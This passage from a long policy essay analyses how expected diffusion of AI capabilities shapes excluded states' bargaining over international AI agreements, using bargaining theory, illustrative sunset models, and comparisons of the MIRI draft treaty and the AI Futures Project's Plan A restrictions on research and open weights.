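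Governments also ask for a share in decisions. Global Issues' *The Risks Artificial Intelligence Pose for the Global South* (2025) reported that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said at the 2025 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies that AI must not become "a privilege for a handful of countries". In their declaration, the members asked for developing countries to have a part in decisions about AI. Guyanese minister Kwame McCoy made a similar appeal for small states, according to the Guyana Chronicle's *Guyana calls for inclusive global AI governance at Hong Kong forum*. Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026) records that speakers at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 wanted smaller countries to help develop AI as well as govern it.

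Few of these countries ask to match the leaders. The Lowy Institute calls competing with the superpowers across the board unrealistic. That may be why the demands are modest, since a government has little reason to ask publicly for something it cannot get. A country that settles for access today might want parity if it became affordable, or if a neighbour acquired it.

### Whether dignity requires more than capability

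A state that has downloaded a model that meets all its needs could still object that other governments decided what it may build. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* sets out three arguments from political philosophy against restricting access to AI. The first is that trade should give every participant fair gains, and the second is that countries which depend on one another should share essential resources fairly. Both lose much of their force if the state can get what it needs. The third is that powerful states wrong others by coercing them without a justification those others could accept, and this objection applies however good the state's models are.

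Even if the restriction protects everyone, including the excluded state, as its defenders usually reply, that is not a reason for only some governments to write it. The coercion argument is stronger against export controls, which one country imposes, than against a treaty that a state chose to sign. The argument against a treaty is stronger if the state would have lost access to chips by refusing to sign.

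A government that wants weapons or an industrial advantage can also appeal to dignity to hide its motives. The alternatives it would accept give some indication of what those motives are. Singh asked for either universal disarmament or equal security for all, so in principle India would have accepted having no bomb if nobody else had one. This was easy to offer when the nuclear powers had no intention of disarming. Still, it shows that restricting the leaders can answer a complaint about inequality without followers having to catch up. A training cap that binds incumbents would remove the formal inequality on the first day, but incumbents would keep their head start.

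A say in the rules does not require a sunset either, since the parties can grant it when they sign. Kumar concedes that even fair and public criteria would sort countries into groups, and that technologically stronger states would have more influence over the criteria. He defends shared governance only as better than none.

### When late access is enough

Late access is enough for a state that wants AI for a purpose requiring a fairly stable level of capability, provided the state can keep the model and run it on its own hardware.

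How much the promised sunset still adds depends on how much of the value of freedom comes from such purposes. In the earlier example, diffusion supplied 30 of the 100 that freedom was worth, and the promise added another 28. A state facing a dangerous rival with frontier AI could be in that position. For a state without such a rival, fixed needs might make up 80 of the 100. If diffusion meets those needs, the same promise adds only 8.

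A sunset may come too late for a state with a dangerous rival, even if the incumbents honour it. If the rival is an incumbent and can exploit its lead in year four, permission for the state to train its own models in year ten will not undo the damage. The state would need protection during the restriction, or a limit that also binds its rival.

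## How expected diffusion changes a state's bargaining position

A state that expects the sunset to come too late can ask for more before it signs, such as protection from a rival, cheap access to existing models or a seat on the body that runs the agreement. What it can get depends partly on how well it would do by refusing. Refusing looks better if AI capabilities will soon reach the state anyway, but that does not always get it a better deal.

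Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a treaty always has many possible versions, and that states must bargain over which one to adopt before they can cooperate to enforce it. Bargaining and enforcement affect each other, since a state that doubts the promised sunset will demand more at the start.

### When an outside option matters

The usual starting point is a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Two parties take turns proposing how to divide something, and every refusal costs both of them time. If getting 1 in the next round is worth δ today to either party, the first to propose gets

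1 / (1 + δ)

of the total. With δ at 0.9, that is about 53%. If the parties exchange offers more quickly, δ approaches 1 and the split approaches half and half.

An outside option is what a party can get elsewhere if it doesn't make the deal. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates this with a house sale. Aruna will not sell for less than £50,000, Mohan would pay up to £70,000, and if they are equally patient they settle on £60,000. An offer of £59,000 from another buyer doesn't change the price, because Mohan knows that Aruna would rather take his £60,000 than sell for less. If the other buyer offers £65,000, Mohan has to match it.

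Economists call this the outside option principle. If an outside option improves a party's payoff, it raises that payoff to exactly what the option is worth (Abreu and Manea, 2025, *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*). An older method gives each party the value of its outside option and then splits the rest, so the £59,000 offer would raise the price to £64,500. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two predictions in the laboratory and found that the outside option principle performed well.

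Muthoo also describes inside options, which are what a party gets while the bargaining continues. For example, someone selling a house can hold out longer if she enjoys living in it. Similarly, a state that has not yet signed can keep downloading open-weight models during the talks. This strengthens its position even if never signing would be unattractive. It may also partly offset a disadvantage Muthoo sees for poor countries, which tend to get worse terms from rich ones because they need a deal sooner.

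### A model of the decision to join

The following model is illustrative, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Access to advanced AI is worth 1 a year to a state for ever, and the state discounts the future at 10% a year. Access that starts in year x is therefore worth

10 / 1.1ˣ

today. The agreement promises a sunset in year 10. If the incumbents keep their word, membership is worth 3.86. If they break it, members must wait until year 15, and membership is worth 2.39. A state that refuses to sign gets access through diffusion in year d. (The D in earlier formulas was the value of diffusion, whereas d is the date when it arrives.) If q is again the chance that the incumbents keep their word, the state joins when

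3.86q + 2.39(1 − q) ≥ 10 / 1.1ᵈ

| Year diffusion reaches a refuser (d) | Value of refusing | Lowest q at which the state joins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.21 | even 100% is not enough |
| 8 | 4.67 | even 100% is not enough |
| 10 | 3.86 | 100% |
| 11 | 3.50 | 76% |
| 12 | 3.19 | 54% |
| 13 | 2.90 | 34% |
| 14 | 2.63 | 16% |
| 15 | 2.39 | 0% |

The incumbents' promise affects the state's decision only if diffusion would arrive between year 10 and year 15. If diffusion would arrive sooner, the state refuses even a promise it fully trusts, unless it gets something else in return. If it would arrive later, the state joins even if it is sure the incumbents will break the promise. Between those dates, shifting the arrival of diffusion by one year changes the trust the state needs by 16 to 24 percentage points.

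A real state's place in the table depends on what it wants. If it wants only the capability that the leaders had on signing day, and open-weight releases keep trailing the leaders by about as much as they have recently, d could be about 1. If it wants to match the leaders, diffusion may never be enough.

The model also assumes that members give up the benefits of diffusion. If members could use the same downloaded AI models as states that refuse to join, a state would lose nothing by joining, and diffusion would give it no leverage. Real agreements may let members keep some of these benefits. Scher and colleagues, for example, want members to keep using current AI applications, so a state satisfied with those would have little reason to demand compensation.

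### Sanctions and payments

Incumbents can close the gap by paying members, punishing refusers, or both. Suppose members receive m a year for ten years, and sanctions cost refusers s a year for the same period. At the model's discount rate, 1 a year for ten years is worth 6.14 today, so the state joins when

3.86q + 2.39(1 − q) + 6.14m ≥ 10 / 1.1ᵈ − 6.14s

If d is 5 and the promise is completely reliable, m and s must add up to at least 0.38 of the annual value of access. If the state thinks there is a 40% chance that the incumbents will keep their word, that minimum rises to 0.53. Distrust of the sunset therefore adds about 0.14 a year to the payments or sanctions the incumbents need.

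Payments and sanctions are interchangeable in this formula, but the incumbents must pay a member every year, while a sanction that deters refusal costs them little because they never have to impose it. The threat must be credible, however. Muthoo gives the example of a thief with a stolen $1 million and a policeman who takes bribes. They split the money equally however harsh the legal penalty, because the policeman would get nothing by reporting the thief and so cannot credibly threaten to. An excluded state could likewise ignore a threat of sanctions if imposing them would lose the incumbents valuable trade and gain them nothing. Incumbents who fear what the state might build would have more reason to carry out the threat.

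Counting only the sanctions that governments impose can be misleading, as the record of nuclear sanctions shows. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) review the political scientist Nicholas Miller's book on American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. One reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, notes that sanctions against existing weapons programmes succeeded in only three of 22 cases. But governments that expected sanctions to hurt may never have started a programme, so those that did were mostly the most determined.

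Another reviewer, Andrew Coe, doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. He argues that rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both expected to receive them whether or not they gave up their weapons programmes. The same problem would arise if incumbents offered to find and fix flaws in widely used software, since refusers use that software too. Access to computing power in a monitored data centre would be a better reward because incumbents can deny it to refusers.

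Scher and colleagues propose both methods. Members would get benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and refusers might face economic sanctions. States with leverage over AI development might also get a seat on the agreement's executive council, which would start with only the United States and China. The incentives might have to be large. Scher and colleagues expect that without global enforcement, the next-closest country would overtake a US–China agreement in a couple of years. If d is 2 for that country, refusing is worth 8.26, and payments and sanctions must total 0.72 a year even if it fully trusts the sunset. The countries that incumbents most need as members would therefore need the largest incentives to join.

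A state may also get more than the minimum needed to make it sign. Suppose the agreement creates benefits worth 8, which the state and the incumbents would split equally if neither had an outside option. With d at 12, refusing is worth 3.19 to the state, which is less than an equal share, so the state still gets 4. It would also get 4 if sanctions cut the value of refusing to 2. With d at 5, refusing is worth 6.21, so the incumbents must offer that much, and sanctions would let them offer less.

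This calculation assumes that both sides can make offers. If the incumbents can present a finished treaty and refuse to change it, they need to offer another state only slightly more than it would get by staying out, so every sanction on staying out lets them offer less. Small states joining a treaty that Washington and Beijing have already drafted would probably be closer to this second case.

### When a sunset is cheap to honour

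Diffusion also affects the incumbents' decision in year ten. Suppose that keeping a member excluded is worth 1 a year to them, and that diffusion will reach the member n years after the promised sunset whatever they do. By breaking their word, they gain

10(1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ)

valued in year ten. If diffusion is a year away, that is only 0.91. If it is five years away, they gain 3.79, and if it will never come, they gain 10. Suppose a breach would cost them 2 in damaged reputation and lost trade. They would then keep the promise if diffusion were due within about 2.3 years.

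Diffusion can therefore reduce the time inconsistency of a promised sunset, because incumbents gain little by breaking a promise to allow what they will soon be unable to prevent. It could also persuade a state to join. Suppose a state that refuses gets access in year 12, and incumbents' loss from a breach is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6. If incumbents can keep members waiting until year 15, there is a 37% chance that they honour the sunset. Joining is then worth 2.93, less than the 3.19 from refusing. If diffusion will reach members in year 12 as well, the chance rises to 71% and joining is worth 3.66, so the state joins.

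However, the promise becomes more credible only as it becomes less valuable to the state, because an honoured sunset saves the state only the n years it would otherwise have waited for access. If the incumbents value a year of exclusion as much as the state values a year of access, they will not honour any sunset worth more than 2 to the state in year ten.

A promise can be both valuable and credible if access matters more to the state than exclusion does to the incumbents. If exclusion is worth only 0.25 a year to the incumbents, they would honour the sunset even if diffusion were nearly 17 years away. A distant country that wants AI for its hospitals might be in this position.

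Expected diffusion may reduce both the gain from breaking a sunset promise and the penalty for doing so. If everyone expects the restriction to be meaningless within a year, other governments may not bother to punish incumbents for extending it.

Some years of exclusion are worth more than others. Incumbents who expect a decisive military advantage, or a solution to a serious safety problem, in year 11 might value that year at 5. They would then accept the penalty of 2 and keep the restriction even if diffusion were certain to end it in year 12. Diffusion is therefore more likely to make a sunset credible for ordinary economic uses of AI than for the dangerous capabilities that might justify an agreement.

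### When incumbents can delay diffusion

Incumbents can also influence when diffusion occurs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) finds that slowing diffusion to a follower means the follower takes longer to catch up. In the illustrative model, controls that raise d from 5 to 12 cut the value of refusing from 6.21 to 3.19. A state that would have demanded a payment worth 2.35 to join now joins without payment, provided it trusts the sunset.

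Controls become more attractive to incumbents as the number of excluded states grows. Paying 30 such states to join would cost about 71. Stopping the release of open-weight models would weaken every state's outside option at once, and the cost would hardly depend on the number of states. Controls also have costs, such as lost sales and slower research, but incumbents would choose them whenever they cost less than the payments.

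The early controls that Barnett proposes would leave excluded states with worse alternatives to an agreement before negotiations even began, whether or not anyone intended this.

If the same controls applied to members too, the state would be more willing to sign, but the incumbents would be less likely to honor the promised sunset. If the controls delayed diffusion from two years after the sunset to five, the incumbents' gain from breaking their word would rise from 1.74 to 3.79.

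All this assumes that the incumbents act together. Suppose instead that Washington and Beijing lead rival groups, and a state can join only one. Its membership is worth 10 to Washington and 8 to Beijing. The state would get 5 if it could bargain only with Washington, but when it can bargain with both, the outside option principle predicts that Washington will give the state 8 to keep it from joining Beijing.

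Abreu and Manea show that this prediction can fail, because the state must also negotiate the value of its outside option. If the parties are very patient, any price from 5 to 10 is possible. The price can fall below 8 if both buyers expect the state to return to the one it last failed to reach a deal with, because they then barely compete. It can rise above 8 if Washington accepts poor terms to avoid a long delay while the state negotiates with Beijing. The range narrows to 8 only if earlier failed talks do not affect the parties' behaviour too strongly. If Washington and Beijing agree not to compete, the state again faces a single buyer and the price returns to 5.

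### Superpower collusion over nuclear weapons

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union reached an understanding of this kind about nuclear weapons. It combines two explanations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One is that the treaty was a grand bargain that most states joined willingly, because they preferred giving up nuclear weapons to living in a world where many countries had them. The other is that it was a cartel that the superpowers imposed. Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty needed both voluntary compliance and coercion. Some states would comply only under pressure, and coercing them was practical only because most others complied voluntarily.

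In the review by Saunders and colleagues, Coe explains why the superpowers did better by opposing nuclear proliferation everywhere, even among their own allies. If the United States had helped its allies get nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have done the same for its own. Neither would have gained much advantage over the other, and both would have lost influence over allies that no longer needed their protection.

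Faster diffusion would make this arrangement harder to sustain for AI. Suppose that there are 100 excluded states, that the year d in which each expects access is spread evenly from year 5 to year 25, and that q is 54%. The 35 states that expect access before year 12 refuse to join. If diffusion then speeds up by five years for everyone, 60 refuse. A coalition able to coerce 35 states might not be able to coerce 60.

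The superpowers' motives may also differ from those they had with nuclear weapons, which made client states less dependent on them. A country that runs its ministries on rented American models becomes more dependent on the United States. Washington and Beijing may therefore expect to gain influence by spreading AI, and so have a reason to compete for customers. They also cannot restrict open-weight models to friendly countries.

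Specialists have given the theory mixed reviews. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with newly nuclear allies such as France and China drove the superpowers together. He puts more weight on Soviet fears about West Germany and on the superpowers' growing ability to destroy each other. If he is right, American and Chinese leaders may need to fear each other's AI before they cooperate to restrict everyone else's.

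The political scientist Julia Macdonald finds the theory convincing for the Cold War but asks whether it can explain a world without two superpowers. AI now has two clear leaders, which makes the Cold War comparison more useful. But two leaders do not necessarily cooperate. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great-power competition is eroding even nuclear cooperation. *The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter 2023) also argues that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective.

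Hal Brands, another reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's collection, points out a benefit of joining that the illustrative model omits. On Coe and Vaynman's account, states were willing to go without nuclear weapons largely because they expected the superpowers to stop their rivals from getting them. An AI agreement could offer the same reassurance, but not if diffusion brought the restricted capabilities to a member's neighbours anyway.

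### Uncertainty and bluffing

Nobody can know d in advance, partly because estimates of how fast costs fall vary widely. This uncertainty makes refusing more attractive if the state cares only about average outcomes. If d is certain to be 12, refusing is worth 3.19. If d is equally likely to be 5 or 19, the average is still 12, but refusing is worth 3.92, because the state gains more from early access than it loses from a long delay. It would then refuse even a completely reliable sunset, which is worth 3.86, though a cautious government might still prefer the sunset's fixed date.

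A state may know more than the incumbents about its engineers, its chips and what it is willing to run without permission, so it has a reason to claim that diffusion will reach it soon. Van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, show why the incumbents might ignore such claims. They study cases where both sides know that some agreement would benefit them, but only each side knows what it gains from refusing. If those private gains are unrelated, an arrangement that always produces an efficient deal cannot give a party better terms for gaining more from refusing, because every party would then claim to gain more.

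Suppose half the excluded states expect diffusion in year 5 and half in year 12, all of them trust the sunset, and the incumbents cannot tell which are which. Paying every state 2.35 would bring them all in, while paying nothing would bring in only those that expect diffusion in year 12. The incumbents do better by paying everyone if each member is worth more than about 4.7 to them. The states that expect diffusion in year 12 then collect 2.35 each, though they would have joined without it.

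Some states might prove their claims by holding out. Muthoo describes strikes and other costly delays as ways for one side to convince the other of something it cannot verify directly. In a model by the economist Dongkyu Chang, a seller who doesn't know a buyer's outside option sometimes faces delay even under the seller's best arrangement. Waiting would eventually expose a false claim about AI access, since a state that predicted access by year 5 would have to show in year 6 that it had access, but the incumbents would go without that state's signature in the meantime.

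Incumbents can check a government's claims more quickly by looking at its hardware. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to users, a government that says it will soon serve 50 million people with downloaded models needs about 43,000 H100s, and the incumbents may have a rough idea of whether it has them. They would find it much harder to judge a claim about a secret training method.

Bluffing can also be dangerous. Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe model a state that is developing nuclear weapons and a rival that can see its progress only imperfectly. Without a deal, the rival waits to attack until the weapon seems imminent. It sometimes waits too long and sometimes starts a war by mistake. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, the coalition could disrupt a refusing state's attempt to build superintelligence. Exaggerating progress to get a larger payment might therefore bring on sabotage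 or tighter chip controls. The same threat would give a state that was close to superintelligence reason to hide its progress until it had finished.

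## Agreements that would slow diffusion by restricting open weights and publication

The lags measured so far, of a few months, come from years when developers could freely train large models and publish them. An agreement could end that freedom. How much longer an excluded state would then wait for a capability depends on which ways of getting it the agreement blocks.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

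Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has halted. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by picking up what the leader already knows. Diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, so a follower that is behind by G advances at a speed of a + δG. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed:

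dG/dt = −(a + δG)

If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which takes

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

The catch-up time is longer than the lag. A follower that had been keeping pace was G₀/(a + δG₀) months behind, and dividing T* by that lag gives

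(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

which is above 1 whenever there is any diffusion. The follower slows down as it gets closer because it has less left to copy. Gan assumes a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12, so the ratio is 2. That requires a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 0.13, which means that diffusion supplies roughly 80% of the follower's progress at first. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months. The other 31% takes six months more, and by the end the follower is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

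An agreement could reduce a, for example by denying chips to the follower, or reduce δ by keeping methods and weights secret. The first row of this table uses Gan's inputs, and the other rows apply his formula to cuts of different sizes.

| Follower's own research | Diffusion rate | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 12 months |
| Unchanged | Half | 16 months |
| A tenth | Unchanged | 28 months |
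| Unchanged | None | 30 months |
| A tenth | A tenth | 120 months |
| A tenth | None | 295 months |

Even if one of the two is cut severely, the follower catches up with the halted leader in less than three years, because the other still works. Cutting both to a tenth leaves u unchanged but makes everything ten times slower, so the catch-up time rises to ten years.

These figures assume constant speeds. In Gan's fuller model, compute grows and better models speed up research, so halving diffusion raises the catch-up time only to 14.9 months. More importantly, the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured a catch-up time because no leader has ever halted. Gan also considers lags of four and eight months, with the catch-up time still at 12 months. With a four-month lag, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's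 initial progress, and ending it completely would stretch the catch-up time to about 67 months. With an eight-month lag, diffusion supplies 58%, and ending it would stretch the catch-up time to only 19 months.

### What the MIRI draft restricts

The MIRI draft would reduce both a and δ. At the rental price assumed earlier, a training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.4 million, so a state with $10 million could afford a run seven times as large as the draft permits. Such a state would therefore benefit from better methods but no longer from more money.

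Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research too. Their Article VIII covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, training methods that would work outside monitored facilities, and improvements in AI chips or their manufacture. A technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or prohibited. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Applied work such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery would remain legal.

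If these limits worked perfectly, the price of a given capability would stop falling. In the earlier waiting-time formula, ln(C/B)/ln(r), the yearly improvement factor r would be 1, and the state with $10 million would never be able to afford the $1 billion capability.

The articles on training and research do not expressly forbid releasing weights. Such a ban would add little, since members could not legally train new models above the limit and so would have none to publish. Developers could apparently still publish the weights of smaller models, though perhaps not the methods behind them.

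Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 older models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones with public weights, and would instead limit any further training of these models to 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek's final R1 run took 41,000 chip-hours, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP at the 40% rate assumed earlier, so a state could turn an older base model into a reasoning model within the limit. But a run of that size would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list.

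The If Anyone Builds It companion text restricts research more broadly, covering any improvement in the methods behind frontier models that raises their capabilities or makes AI more efficient to develop or use. It defines those methods to include generating training data, so a better way to distil a model would probably be covered.

It also sets out rules for chips, under which officials would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to everyone else. They would scrutinize sales of chipmaking equipment more closely, even between members, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw. Non-members could at first rent monitored chips located in member countries, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could later cut off this access, along with access to hosted models.

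### What Plan A restricts

The AI Futures Project takes nearly the opposite approach to publication in Plan A, the central recommendation of its *AI 2040* scenario. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts. During the pause, developers may train models only in audited data centres. The two countries restart frontier development in 2040, which is the closest thing in the plan to a sunset.

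Plan A would make research public but not the best model weights. It bans further advanced open-weight models, as the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out, so people would have to run new models on computers that governments can monitor. The Consortium, the group of governments that runs the agreement, can release models to the public, but these are supposed to be bad at AI research. An excluded state could use such a model in its hospitals but would get little help from it in building a better model.

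In the plan, publication alerts regulators to techniques they may want to ban. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. Other companies and nonprofits quickly notice the published results. American regulators want a ban, while their Chinese counterparts see no problem. The two presidents argue over the phone, and China agrees to ban the technique if the United States does too. If the company had kept its results secret, the Americans might not have known about them.

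Public research would help an excluded state less than it appears to, because Plan A also deliberately holds back algorithmic progress so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. Published methods then mainly help those with the chips to use them. If algorithms stood still and computing per dollar grew by a factor of 1.4 each year, the state with $10 million would wait almost 14 years for the $1 billion capability, compared with 4.2 years if costs fell threefold a year.

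| Route to a capability | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Not above 10²⁴ FLOP | Only in audited data centres during the pause |
| Learning new methods | No publication of prohibited research | Research is public |
| Downloading new weights | No express ban, but no legal model above the training limit | Ban on further advanced models |
| Using weights already released | Permitted, with further training limited to 10²³ FLOP | Outside the ban on further models |
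| Buying chips | Members only, in monitored facilities above 16 H100s | Inspectors count chips and audit data centres |

### How inspectors could check limits on research

Inspectors can count chips, but research may leave no physical trace, so Scher and colleagues propose monitoring researchers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tens of millions may know the basics of AI, which is far too many people to monitor.

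Each member would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain which research is restricted and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they work now and place auditors in high-risk organisations. *If Anyone Builds It* also proposes tracking these former researchers' whereabouts. Scher and colleagues cite a centre founded in 1994 that kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs, which suggests that offering researchers other work could help as much as monitoring them.

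Training runs would provide a second kind of evidence of forbidden research. Anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to hand over the code and data in advance, and an unfamiliar technique would suggest a violation. Officials would also test the finished models. If models trained with the same compute kept getting better, that would mean research had continued somewhere.

The draft relies on whistleblowers too, offering them legal protection and asylum. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent chance w of reporting it in any year. The chance that n people keep the secret for T years is

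(1 − w)^(nT)

If each person on a secret project has a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 200 people has a 13% chance of staying secret for one year and almost no chance of lasting five. A project with ten people has a 60% chance of lasting five years. The 1% is invented, but Scher and colleagues also think intelligence agencies would probably notice large efforts and could miss a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary hardware. Such a group could find a method that makes the training limit irrelevant.

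The United States and China, the two members of the executive council, would both have to approve any inspection of a suspicious site, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues expect the two governments to rely heavily on their own intelligence services. The If Anyone Builds It draft would let a majority of a 15-member council order an inspection, making it harder for one country to block.

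Verifying compliance also gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Gan points out that if chips keep accumulating while model development is paused, a follower that starts cheating later has more compute to use. In his model, a follower that starts secretly advancing on the first day needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier, but one that starts after two years needs only 5.7. Inspectors then have less than half as long to catch it, and deterring it takes about twice as much monitoring.

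Gan assigns invented values to the costs and benefits and finds that monitoring remains worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement never starts. Gan warns against reading these figures as treaty lifetimes, but they suggest that an agreement that limits training while letting computing power grow could collapse well before a ten-year sunset. The MIRI draft's ban on research into better chips would slow that growth, though the draft lets factories keep making existing designs.

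### The cost to science

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They defend it because a limit on compute alone would lose its effect as methods improved. They hope the restriction can be narrow and do almost no damage outside AI.

They cite American precedents. Under a 1946 law, information about making atomic weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The United States also controlled cryptography as a weapon until 1996. But the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the 1946 law's secrecy rule violates free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from printing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

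The comparison with atomic weapons is also weaker than it seems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that much of the relevant knowledge about AI is already spread across private companies. An exemption for applied work may also be hard to enforce, since a technique that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model with a tenth of the compute might do the same for a general-purpose model. The official who runs the technical body could widen the restrictions immediately for 30 days, but keeping the wider restrictions after that would require approval from the United States and China.

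Some people think Plan A restricts research too little. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that scientists will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted to confine advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and to have Chinese officials work in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. An author of the plan replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and companies' safety claims. The author was open to stricter limits if governments wanted them and someone found a way to reduce the harms of secrecy.

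Another commenter asked what would happen once the two governments had found such an algorithm under shared secrecy. Both would know it, and either could run it without telling the other. The first commenter admitted that this would still be very bad news and said the main benefit of secrecy was delay. Excluded states would find the arrangement especially unattractive, because it would keep the discovery from everyone except the two countries that already lead.

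### Surveillance and concentrated power

A ban on new open weights leaves people dependent on computers that someone else controls. A critic of Plan A writes in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan would give governments physical access to the readable text passing through nearly all AI systems. The plan reserves some computing for consumers without storing their data, but the critic considers the amounts tiny. Full privacy protection would cover at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while 100 billion H100-equivalents would have no protection. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of chips to users, 100,000 chips would serve about 115 million people. The critic also sees little to stop a government from dropping the privacy rules once it has access.

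An author replying for the AI Futures Project argued that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives the project has described. Under Plan A, he wrote, more companies in more countries would have frontier AI, and the public would see far more of how developers train it and governments regulate it. Axios reported that spreading power across companies and countries is one of the plan's aims. But a commenter on the critique replied that whoever carries out such a plan will always prefer a version that gives them more power. Publishing research does little to keep them from gaining that power if governments alone decide who may run the resulting AI systems.

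The critic also complains that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Countries would argue until most of them, weighted by bargaining power, agreed that a practice was unsafe. The same author said that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He thought that even the loose version would be better than no agreement. That may be true for Washington and Beijing, but a small state would have little influence in these disputes, including any over whether to restart development in 2040.

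The MIRI draft has a procedure for lifting restrictions, but it gives the final say to the same two countries. Its council acts only by consensus, so either country could stop a restriction from being lifted. Other members may suggest amendments, but the council can ignore them. Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their plan invites authoritarian abuse by saying that, without an agreement, they expect between one and ten people to control superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close, but it doesn't explain why states outside the council should have no vote on when the restrictions end.

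### Released weights and states outside the agreement

Nobody can recall weights that are already public, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, so a ban on open weights affects only future models. A state that expects a ban can first save copies of every leading open model.

If recent lags continue until the ban begins, those copies will then be four to ten months behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues note that someone could later discover a new way of prompting an old model that makes it much more capable, and their definition of restricted training methods does not include prompting. Under Plan A, the state could also read every new paper and try the methods on its old models.

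States that refuse to sign cause a different problem. If a university in a non-member country publishes a more efficient training method, engineers everywhere can read it, including those in countries that ban such research. Denying the country chips would make the discovery less likely, but much theoretical work needs few chips. Scher and colleagues propose responding to an attempt to build superintelligence with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. These threats are better suited to stopping a large data centre than theoretical research at a university.

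China might decline to join. The critic of Plan A estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States in AI but ahead in batteries, robots and much other manufacturing, and doubted that it would accept such an intrusive deal to avoid a defeat it may not expect. The author replied that the country falling behind usually wants a deal more, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. Either way, the diffusion that keeps China close to the frontier affects which government would need persuading.

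Plan A's ban on open weights may be the easiest restriction in the two designs to give up. The same author wrote that the plan "would still work OK without the open-weights ban". His reply was brief and gave no detailed argument, but the plan relies mainly on public research and control over large data centres, and both would remain. Without the ban, a secret project could start from a better model. But if the plan would still work, an excluded state has good grounds to ask for the ban's removal before signing. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, consider their research limits necessary.

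### What a working restriction does to the sunset

Suppose an agreement halts the leaders' AI development for ten years but doesn't restrict diffusion or other countries' research. With Gan's inputs, a follower six months behind reaches the level where the leaders stopped after one year, so the sunset doesn't help a state that wants only that level. If the agreement cuts both diffusion and the follower's own research to a tenth, the follower reaches that level after ten years, just as the restrictions are due to end. If it stops diffusion entirely and cuts the follower's research to a tenth, catching up under the restrictions would take almost 25 years, so an honoured sunset could save the state up to 15 years.

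The agreement that would make the state depend most on the promise would also give incumbents the strongest reason to break it. In the previous section's model, incumbents gain about 7.5 by extending a restriction that diffusion would not end for almost 15 more years, far more than the assumed penalty of 2.

Real restrictions would probably leak more than this, through small research groups, states outside the agreement and models that people had already downloaded. A state that needs only what the downloaded models can do would lose little even under a strict agreement. For anything more capable, incumbents would contradict themselves if they assured other governments both that the restrictions will work and that the end date hardly matters because access will come anyway. The sunset would also have to cover the limits on research and publication. If it ended only the limit on training,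 a state could train larger models, but only with methods that had barely improved since it signed.

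## What incumbents did when earlier controlled technologies spread

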